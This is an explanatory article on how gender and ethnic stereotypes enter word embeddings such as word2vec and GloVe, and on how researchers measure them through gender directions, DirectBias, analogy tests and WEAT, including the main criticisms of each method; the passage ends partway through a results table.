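# Bias in word embeddings and its effects on restaurant reviews, résumé screening and candidate ranking

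## What is a word embedding, and how does a stereotype get into one?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. A program builds the table from a large body of text, called a corpus, by recording which words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so software can treat "résumé" and "CV" as near-synonyms without being given a definition of either. From 2013 onwards, researchers and companies used these tables in web search, in programs that judge whether a review is favourable, and in programs that read job applications. In 2016, two research groups reported that the tables also contained stereotypes about gender and ethnicity. The debate since then has been about how to measure those stereotypes, whether they can be removed, and whether they affect the people whose reviews and résumés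 a program scores.

### Vectors from neighbouring words

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the example sentence "There are two cookies left on the table". With a window of two words on each side, the context of "cookies" is "are", "two", "left" and "on". Moving that window through a whole corpus and counting how often each word appears in the window of every other word gives each word a row of counts. In the textbook's illustration, the row for "cherry" has 442 under "pie" and 2 under "computer", and the row for "strawberry" follows the same pattern.

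The usual measure of likeness between two such rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Multiply the matching entries, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose there are only two columns, "pie" and "computer", and the invented counts are cherry = (3, 1), strawberry = (4, 2) and laptop = (1, 3). For cherry and strawberry, the dot product is 3×4 + 1×2 = 14. Dividing it by the product of the lengths, √10 × √20 ≈ 14.14, gives a cosine of 0.99. For cherry and laptop, the dot product is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 and the product of the lengths is 10, so the cosine is 0.6. Doubling both of strawberry's counts would not change its cosine with cherry, because the angle does not depend on length, so a rare word and a common one can still have a high cosine. The cosine ranges from 1 for the same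 direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

A table of raw counts is unwieldy because it needs a column for every word in the vocabulary. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method from Google that learns a few hundred numbers per word instead. It starts with random vectors and improves them by prediction. One variant, continuous bag-of-words, averages the vectors of the surrounding words (four on each side worked best) to predict the word in the middle. The other, skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict its neighbours. In the form of skip-gram that van Duijn and colleagues describe, each training step moves a word's vector slightly closer to those of its real neighbours and slightly further from those of words drawn at random. The vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" move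 closer together because they have to predict many of the same neighbours. Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

GloVe, the other standard method, goes back to counts over the whole corpus. Its starting point is a ratio. In a corpus of six billion words, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, found "solid" 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratio picks out the words that tell ice from steam and lets the rest cancel. GloVe therefore looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

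wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appears in the context of word i, wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector that word j has for its role as context, and the two b terms are constants that soak up how common each word is. Training minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur, and pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences get less weight because their counts are noisy. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, subtracting the vector for "steam" from the vector for "ice" gives a direction with "solid" towards one end and "gas" towards the other.

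### Analogies by arithmetic

The program also uses differences between vectors to solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to x". It computes king − man + woman and searches the table for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. With toy vectors man = (2, 1), woman = (2, 3) and king = (5, 1), the result is (5, 3), and if "queen" lies near that point, the search returns it. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled dimensions, yet the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". GloVe's ratios suggest that this happens because the words that appear more often near "king" than near "queen", such as "he" and "his", are much the same as the words that appear more often near "man" than near "woman".

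The search skips the three words in the question, so "king" can never be the answer. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 such questions, on capitals, currencies, plurals and verb forms as well as family terms, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected word exactly. Pennington and colleagues reached 75% accuracy on them. The arithmetic does not distinguish definitions from prejudices. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same steps that yield "queen" complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker".

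### What a phrase count misses

Counting phrases can't replace vectors for finding such associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in print than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Anyone who went by those counts would conclude that nursing is a more masculine occupation than playing quarterback.

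The problem is reporting bias, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) describes as a mismatch between how often text mentions a kind of situation and how likely it is in the world. Writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. "Female nurse" is rare because most readers already take "nurse" to mean a woman, so writers specify the gender only when the nurse is a man.

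Nevertheless, "nurse" lies nearer to "female" than to "male" in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to "second-order" learning. A first-order method measures whether two words occur together, while an embedding also reflects whether they occur near the same third words. "Nurse" and "woman" can therefore end up close together without ever sharing a sentence, if both appear often enough near "she", "her" or "mother". An occasional "male" just before "nurse" has little effect by comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may overcome reporting bias in some cases, and this requires a lot of text. But it explains how a stereotype that people rarely state can still end up in the vectors.

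### Static embeddings, contextual models and text embedding models

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. "Bank" has the same vector whether it refers to money or a river. Contextual models, such as BERT and the GPT family, compute a new vector for each occurrence from the words around it, so "bank" gets different vectors near "withdraw" and near "swimmer". *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that static vectors can explain less than 5% of the variance in BERT's contextual ones.

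A text embedding model turns a whole sentence or document, such as a résumé, into one vector. Early systems did this crudely, by pooling the static vectors of the words (*Position*, 2025). *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current small model, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 24 layers that adjust each token's vector based on all the others. The model then averages the adjusted vectors, converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the resulting vector to length one. Part of the training rewards a higher cosine between a query and a matching passage than between that query and passages that do not match.

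As of 2026, text embedding models have largely replaced static tables in search, clustering and document matching. They also retrieve the documents that a chatbot uses to answer questions. Developers compare them on a public benchmark, MTEB, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the de facto reference leaderboard. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Google's Gemini Embedding 001 ranked fourth and fifth in the snapshot that *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) used. BERT-type models classify texts and detect sentiment, and GPT-type models write and summarise.

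People still use static embeddings where computing power is scarce or where they want to inspect the vectors. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, released new GloVe tables partly because the 2014 ones had no vector for "covid". A result about a static table does not automatically hold for a text embedding model, which has no fixed vector for "nurse", although cosine similarity is calculated the same way for both.

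### Tracing a bias score to particular articles

Nothing in word2vec or GloVe refers to gender, so a gender stereotype in their embeddings probably comes from the corpus. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) investigated which documents in the corpus were responsible. They used a score called WEAT to measure how much more strongly science words are associated with male terms than arts words are. The score was 1.14, out of a maximum of 2, for a GloVe embedding trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

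Measuring each article's effect on the score directly would mean deleting the article and retraining the embedding, 1.4 million times in all. Brunet and colleagues estimated the effect instead. GloVe's table of counts is the sum of the tables for the individual documents, so they subtracted one document's counts and used influence functions, a tool from statistics, to approximate how far the vectors would shift. To keep the calculation manageable, they held everything except the word vectors constant. They could then calculate each word's shift separately, and only needed to do so for the words in the test.

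They checked the estimates by deleting sets of documents and retraining five times per set. They used sets because two training runs on the same corpus differ by more than the effect of a single article. Across two corpora (the second was Simple English Wikipedia) and two versions of the test, predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with r² of at least 0.985. The score changed significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, compared with two of 36 random sets. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the newspaper corpus, reversed the score. The estimates had not been built for word2vec, but deleting 10,000 articles lowered its score too, from 1.35 to 0.11, and accuracy on analogies did not suffer.

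The articles are mostly unremarkable. Those that raised the score included obituaries of male astronomers and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences". "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about the gap in pay and recognition, lowered it. That article puts words for women near words for astronomy, and training is affected by how close the words are, not by what the article argues. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which is an example of second-order learning.

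The 0.07% figure calls for some caution because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and Brunet and colleagues found that the rarer a word, the more easily a few deletions moved its vector. A handful of articles can therefore shift the average. The word2vec check used the same word lists, so it has the same weakness. The experiment is strong evidence that the score depends on the text, and on identifiable parts of it. It is much weaker evidence that a newspaper's stereotypes are concentrated in a thousand articles that an editor could remove.

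### Three things called "bias"

Accurate obituaries of real astronomers can raise a bias score, so the term "bias" needs a definition. In its widest sense, a bias is any statistical regularity. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) uses the word this way and reserves "prejudice" for harmful cases. An embedding that places flowers nearer than insects to pleasant words has a harmless bias in this sense.

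A stereotype is narrower than a regularity because it is a belief about a group that many people hold. Whether an association counts as a stereotype depends on people, so Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers to judge the associations the team had found. An unequal outcome requires a downstream system, meaning a program that takes embeddings as input and produces a score, a label or a ranking, and somebody who does worse because of it. For example, the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" in an embedding is a regularity, and the assumption that a nurse must be a woman is a stereotype. If a program ranks a man lower for a nursing post because of his sex, that is an unequal outcome, but neither the regularity nor the stereotype proves that this happens.

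Researchers disagree about how far the first sense can be separated from the second. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the draft, argued that "bias is meaning", so removing bias from an embedding damages it, and that bias should be addressed in how a system acts on what it has learned. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III replied in the comments that "male" may correlate with "doctor" but is hardly part of what the word means, so on his view the stereotype could in principle be removed. Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the draft, answered that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use, which on her view includes the stereotype.

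Daumé later co-wrote *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), the best-known criticism of the field. It surveys 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them on embeddings, and finds that many never specify the harm they address. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often focusing on system performance instead. The survey separates representational harms, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group, from allocational harms, in which it distributes jobs or credit unfairly. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

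Papers on embeddings were especially likely to identify a stereotype in the vectors and then justify the work by a hypothetical downstream effect, usually on résumé filtering, without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues quote Brunet and colleagues, who warn that embeddings used "as hiring aids" risk perpetuating "problematic biases" but do not say what those biases would look like or whom they would hurt. This criticism does not affect the document-tracing results, which do not depend on any claim about hiring. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to treat stereotyping as a harm in its own right, whether or not it affects résumé filtering.

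## How is gender bias measured as a direction in the embedding?

In the Google News embedding, "nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man" because all three words refer to people. Its closeness to "woman" alone is therefore weak evidence of bias, so Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the two distances. A difference is harmless for a word such as "brother", which is male by definition, but they call it direct bias for a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words, such as "receptionist" and "softball", that comes from the gender associations of both words.

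The embedding represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The team scaled every vector to length one, so the cosine similarity of two words equals the dot product of their vectors. They kept 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases from the 50,000 most frequent entries.

### Occupations between "she" and "he"

The simplest measurement uses one pair of words, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction. The dot product of an occupation's vector with that direction is its projection, which is positive if the occupation is nearer to "she" and negative if it is nearer to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues chose this pair because both words are frequent and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also mean humankind.

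The occupations furthest towards "she" included homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian. Those furthest towards "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain. The team left out words like "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. Ten American crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between ratings and projections was 0.51, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The occupations' projections in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages correlated at 0.81 with their projections in the word2vec embedding.

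The two embeddings therefore match each other more closely than word2vec matches human stereotypes, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of word2vec or Google News. The match with human stereotypes is only moderate, perhaps because some projections reflect who gets written about. For example, news stories may mention more male philosophers than female ones even if readers don't strongly associate philosophers with either gender.

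The result also depends heavily on the choice of word pair. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, repeated the projection of 320 occupations with ten different pairs, including woman–man, mother–father and gal–guy. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten. Changing the pair moved an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation in 69% of cases, so the disagreement was not limited to words with scores near zero, where a small change can flip the sign. Even with a single pair, she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

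Zhang and colleagues also tested words whose gender they knew in advance: the names of male and female animals, such as "lioness", and character traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists "assertive" as masculine and "compassionate" as feminine. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the projections averaged 0.42 for the animals and 0.17 for the traits. She–he did better than most pairs, with 0.54 and 0.35. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) describes an alternative called RIPA, which keeps each word vector's original length. Its results also depended on the chosen pair, and switching from man–woman to king–queen changed the direction of bias for 91 of the 320 occupations.

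### From ten pairs to one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten word pairs because they expected the gender direction to differ from pair to pair. Unlike "grandmother", for example, "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Each pair also has its own stereotypes, and word counts in any finite corpus are noisy. Four of the pairs are pronouns or first names (she–he, herself–himself, her–his and Mary–John), and the other six are words for people, such as woman–man, gal–guy and female–male.

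To check that these pairs capture what people mean by gender, they asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They kept the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind and checked whether each word was nearer to the correct half of a pair. She–he correctly classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Mary–John correctly classified 75% of the definitional words, and female–male 75% of the stereotypical ones.

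The method for merging the ten pairs is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors spreads out most. For each pair, the program subtracts the midpoint from both words. This leaves two arrows of equal length pointing in opposite directions. If dᵢ is the difference between the two words of pair i, the first principal component is the vector g of length one that makes

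(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

as large as possible. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and three pairs, with differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0). The squares add up to 9 + 9 + 4 = 22 along the first axis and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 along the second. The first axis is the first component, and it explains 22/24, or 92%, of the variance. The small disagreements between the pairs end up in the second component.

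In the Google News embedding, the first component explained most of the variance of the ten differences, and the team took it as the gender direction. For comparison, they drew ten random vectors 1,000 times and found that the explained variance fell only gradually from one component to the next. The figures in Zhang and colleagues fit this result. Two gender differences from the list have an average cosine of 0.5, against 0.00 for the differences between randomly chosen words. If all ten differences had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another, the first component would explain 55% of the variance. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reports that the first component explains about 48% and the first five together nearly 80%, so a single direction captures a large part of what separates the pairs, but far from all of it.

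Even a high share does not prove that the component represents gender. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, found that shuffling the words among the pairs sometimes gave the first component a higher share than the proper pairs did. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that the component can miss gender altogether. In their two-dimensional example, the female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The female words are on the left and the male words on the right, but the pairs differ more vertically than horizontally, so the first component is vertical. A word at (1, 0) is closer to the male words, yet its projection on the component is zero. A word at (0, 1) is equally close to both groups on average and gets the maximum score.

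This happens when the pairs share only a weak common trend. In BERT, Schröder and colleagues found that 25 gendered pairs were poorly aligned, and that the first component mostly reflected two of them. Without those two, it represented the other 23 better. The average cosine of 0.5 in the Google News embedding suggests that the 2016 direction is much safer, but anyone who applies the method to another model should compare the pairs before trusting the component.

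Researchers still look for gender directions in newer models, though often without word pairs. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trains a linear classifier to separate gendered Dutch words by their BERT vectors and uses the classifier's weights as the gender direction. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) assumes that a large language model may encode gender along one dimension, but acknowledges that some notions of gender have several. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) audits a language model on decision tasks by adding a feminine–masculine vector to its internal state at varying strengths. This method intervenes in the model, unlike the 2016 projections, which only describe a table of vectors.

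A line from "he" to "she" also cannot represent anyone who is neither male nor female. Stańczak and Augenstein found that most of the 304 papers they surveyed treated gender as binary. Adding more male-female word pairs would not fix this, and some words that might help, such as "cisgender", are rare in corpora.

### The DirectBias score

With the gender direction g in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced an embedding's direct bias to one number. For a set N of words that should be neutral,

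DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where |N| is the number of words and the sum runs over every word w in N. The absolute value prevents a female-leaning word from cancelling out a male-leaning one, so the score gives the size of the lean but not its direction. The exponent c sets the strictness. If three words have cosines of 0.2, −0.1 and 0, the score is 0.1 for c = 1. For c = 0, any lean at all counts in full, so the score is 2/3. The team suggests c = 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. However, almost every real word has some component along g, so that setting would give nearly every embedding a score close to 1.

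With c = 1, the 327 occupations in the Google News embedding scored 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. But a cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction is about √(2/(πd)). That is 0.046 for 300 dimensions, so the occupations' score is somewhat less than twice what chance would produce. For 100 dimensions, chance alone would produce about 0.08. The score therefore means little on its own, though this baseline is rough because word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions.

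Experiments confirm that the direct bias score depends on the number of dimensions. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles with different numbers of dimensions. The score fell towards zero as the dimensions increased, and so did the average cosine between random words. An engineer could therefore lower the direct bias score by adding dimensions, without changing the corpus. In a comparison of GloVe embeddings, the number of dimensions could also affect whether Twitter or Wikipedia text looked more biased.

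The ranking of occupations within an embedding is better evidence than the 0.08, because Mirzaev and colleagues found it fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards, a range that includes the 300-dimensional Google News vectors. Researchers can also compare corpora if the embeddings have the same number of dimensions and the analysis accounts for the choice of words. When Mirzaev's team resampled the word lists for embeddings of Reddit forums, the difference between the politics and pictures forums was not significant, but the programming forum scored clearly higher than politics.

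DirectBias also measures only bias along the gender direction, g. When Kresin and colleagues deleted that direction, the score fell almost to zero, as its formula implies. The WEAT score, which compares words' cosine similarities to sets of gendered words, changed more slowly and sometimes rose again as they deleted further components.

### Softball and the receptionist

Deleting every gendered word from the embedding would not make the remaining words neutral. To show this, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the line from "football" to "softball", two words that are not gendered by definition. The words near the softball end included "pitcher", as expected, but also "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". "Businessman" and "maestro" were towards the football end.

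Some of these similarities may have nothing to do with gender. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be similar anyway. The team therefore calculated how much of a similarity disappears without the gender direction. They split each vector w into a part along g and a remainder w⊥, and defined the gender share of the similarity between w and v as

β(w, v) = (w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| × |v⊥|)) / (w · v)

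The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the two remainders. Suppose gender is the first of three dimensions, with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their cosine is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. The remainders are (0.8, 0) and (0.48, 0.64), both of length 0.8, and their cosine is 0.384/0.64 = 0.6. So β is (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, or 19%.

For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%, so removing the gender direction leaves only a third of their similarity. Paired with "softball", "waitress" had a β of 35%, "registered nurse" 29% and "bookkeeper" 20%. For "pitcher" it was −1%, because removing the gender direction slightly increased the similarity. A measure of indirect bias should show this kind of difference between "pitcher" and "receptionist".

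Because the formula divides by the original similarity, a small change can produce a large β if the words were not very similar to begin with. β also measures only the gender associations that g captures, so it leaves out any associations with women that "receptionist" and "softball" share in other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent ground truth to check these values against, and the softball example covers only one pair of words.

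### 150 analogies and a crowd

The usual analogy puzzle supplies three words and asks for the fourth, so the person who writes the puzzle already decides where to look for bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted the embedding to produce both words of the second pair. Given only "she" and "he", their program scores every pair of words x and y by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

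A high score means that the step from y to x runs nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". Without the threshold δ, most words would be paired with an extreme word. On the female side, this would be "her", which is much more feminine than almost any other word. The team set δ = 1, which for vectors of length one means an angle of at most 60 degrees between x and y, or a cosine of at least 0.5. The program then listed the highest-scoring pairs without using the same x twice.

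Ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They found 72 pairs gender-appropriate, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter, and 29 stereotyped. All ten workers called midwife–doctor a stereotype, and nine said the same of sewing–carpentry and registered nurse–physician. The 29 also included cupcakes–pizzas and volleyball–football. The paper gives the cut-off as five votes, but its appendix lists 38 pairs with at least five "stereotype" votes and 29 with at least six. About a third of the pairs, such as kinda–guy, fell into neither group.

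The 29 pairs show that when the program searches for word pairs that differ as "she" and "he" do, it finds "nurse" and "surgeon" as well as "sister" and "brother". The workers saw only pairs that the program had already selected for their gender difference, so 19% is the stereotyped share of those pairs, not of the whole embedding.

### An answer the solver cannot give

The analogy in the paper's title came from the standard solver, which takes three words and returns a fourth, rather than from this program, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) point out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*. The pair program drew its words from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

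The standard solver skips the words in the question, which does no harm in the king–queen puzzle. But for "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the unbiased answer is arguably "doctor", and the solver can never return it. It has to name some other word, and then people read that word as evidence of prejudice. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues believe that few people knew about it, especially outside the field. They changed the code to allow input words and ran the famous queries again:

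| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : x | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last column doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. When the solver was allowed to return input words, its average accuracy on ordinary analogies fell from 71% to 21%, mostly because it repeated an input, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from "man" to "woman" is short, so adding it to "king" gives a point close to "king", and the solver returns "king" again if no other word is nearer. Because the solver can repeat "king" for a woman, the answer "doctor" isn't evidence of neutrality either. The version that excludes input words fails in the opposite way, and neither version can distinguish a biased embedding from an unbiased one.

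Zhang and colleagues attribute the answer "homemaker" in "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" to similarity alone. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the solver returns a word close to "computer programmer", and "homemaker" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with it. In the same way, "man is to apple as woman is to x" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. This explains why "homemaker" was a candidate, but not why it ranked above every other word near "computer programmer". The obvious check would be to list the nearest neighbours of "computer programmer" without the step from "man" to "woman".

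The people who choose the queries add further bias. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally reversed the query, and their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions, but one of the answers they then reported ranked about 7,000th on average when Nissim's team repeated the search. Even a top answer can be ambiguous, because "gynecologist" might mean a female kind of doctor or a doctor for women. In their preprint, Nissim and colleagues found that replacing "woman" with "dog" gives "veterinarian", which suggests that the solver may be matching doctors to patients.

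The objection rules out "homemaker" and the doctor–nurse puzzle as evidence of bias, but it does not apply to the occupation projections, DirectBias or the softball example, because none of them uses an analogy solver. "Nurse" is nearer to "she" than to "he" regardless of what a solver returns, and Nissim and colleagues themselves insist that embeddings contain human biases. The problems with those measurements come from the choice of pairs and the number of dimensions.

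The 150 generated pairs are a less clear case. Nobody chose "doctor" or "nurse" in advance, and the crowd workers saw the whole list, so cherry-picking cannot explain the 29 stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues object that the threshold forces the two words of a pair to be similar, but the threshold only determines which pairs are eligible. A pair's rank depends on how closely it parallels she–he. Still, a pair of identical words always scores zero, so this program cannot produce doctor–doctor either. Its settings also affect the result. When Nissim and colleagues used its formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the original settings gave "midwife". Lowering δ from 1 to 0.9 gave "nurse", and 0.8 gave "doctors". Doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 words gave "gynecologist".

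## How does the Word Embedding Association Test work, and what did it find?

The gender direction relies on matched pairs such as "she" and "he". Ethnicity has no such pairs, because no name is the African American counterpart of "Emily" in the way that "he" is the male counterpart of "she". In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) instead compared whole sets of words, which let them study ethnicity, age and illness as well as gender. They modelled their method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people sort words.

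### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, had students sort words on a computer by pressing a key with the left or right forefinger. The version with flowers and insects has five steps. In the first, a student learns to press, say, the left key for flowers and the right key for insects. In the second, the student presses the left key for pleasant words such as "happy" and the right key for unpleasant ones such as "rotten". In the third, the two tasks alternate, so flowers share a key with pleasant words. In the fourth, flowers and insects swap keys. In the fifth, the tasks alternate again, but now insects share a key with pleasant words.

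The 32 students were faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words, by 167 milliseconds on average. Half of them did the combinations in the opposite order, and the gap was larger for those who began with flowers and pleasant words together. To get an effect size, d, the psychologists took logarithms of the reaction times and divided the average difference by its standard deviation across students. The result was 1.35, well above the 0.8 that is conventionally considered a large effect.

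A third experiment replaced flowers and insects with first names more common among White or Black Americans. The 26 participants, all White, were faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words (d = 1.30 for male names and 1.03 for female names). On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had expressed no preference or a preference for Black people, yet all but one of those 19 were also faster with this pairing. Greenwald and colleagues took this as a sign that the test can detect attitudes people disavow. They noted that familiarity could also explain the result, because the students knew the White names better and people tend to like what is familiar.

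IAT and WEAT results each concern two pairings together, so neither pairing can be reported alone. In a blog post about the paper she co-authored, Bryson (2017) explains that the IAT experiment shows people find it easier to group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than to do the reverse. She objects to the usual summary that people find flowers more pleasant than insects.

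### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT uses four sets of words. Two sets of target words, X and Y, which must be the same size, represent the concepts under study, such as mathematics ("algebra", "geometry") and the arts ("poetry", "dance"). Two sets of attribute words, A and B, represent what those concepts may be associated with, such as male terms ("he", "brother") and female terms ("she", "sister"). Cosine similarity replaces reaction time, and a high cosine corresponds to a quick response.

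The association score of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

If "algebra" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male terms and 0.20 with the female terms, its score is 0.10. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The first sum runs over the words in X and the second over the words in Y. The effect size puts the difference on a common scale:

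d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose the scores are 0.10 for "algebra", 0.06 for "geometry", −0.04 for "poetry" and −0.08 for "dance" (all invented). The statistic is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The means of the two pairs are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The four scores have a mean of 0.01 and a population standard deviation of about 0.073, so d is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.9. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, d would be about 1.7. For sets of eight or more words, the choice makes little difference to d.

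The largest possible d is 2. d reaches this value when all the words in X have one score and all the words in Y have another, because the standard deviation is then half the distance between the two groups.

The p-value measures how easily a difference this large could arise if the division into X and Y meant nothing. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a higher statistic than the real one. Four words allow only six splits, and in the example their statistics are 0.28, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. The real split has the highest, so the formula taken literally gives p = 0, but the usual practice is to count the real split as well, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. That is the lowest p-value two words per set can produce, however extreme the scores. Eight words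 per set allow 12,870 splits, which is enough to make a low p-value possible.

If every score in the example were ten times smaller, the statistic would shrink to 0.028, but d would still be 1.9. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of words are cleanly separated, though the gap between them may be very small. If every score were instead 0.2 higher, d would again be 1.9, even though "poetry" and "dance" would both be closer to the male terms than to the female ones. So d can be high even when the arts words lean male, as long as the mathematics words lean male even more.

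### Words as subjects

The formula for d resembles the one used in psychology, but in WEAT the standard deviation measures how much words differ. In the IAT it measures how much people differ, so a large d means that most participants share the association. Caliskan and colleagues point out that their "subjects" are words and that an embedding reveals at most an average over everyone who wrote the corpus. They cannot observe how much those writers varied.

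This also limited which experiments the team could imitate. Greenwald and colleagues had found that Korean American and Japanese American students each paired their own group's surnames more easily with pleasant words. Bryson explains that she and her co-authors could not try a similar experiment because they could not tell which parts of the web each group had written.

### Ten tests on web text

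Caliskan and colleagues used a GloVe embedding that its developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, so the team could not tune the vectors towards a result. They took their word lists from the psychological studies and dropped names that were too rare in the corpus. They then repeated the tests with the word2vec embedding trained on Google News. In the table below, a positive d means the first target set is associated with the first attribute set. The p-values are for GloVe, and the team rounded them up.

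| Target words | Attribute words | d in people (IAT) | d in GloVe | p | d in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
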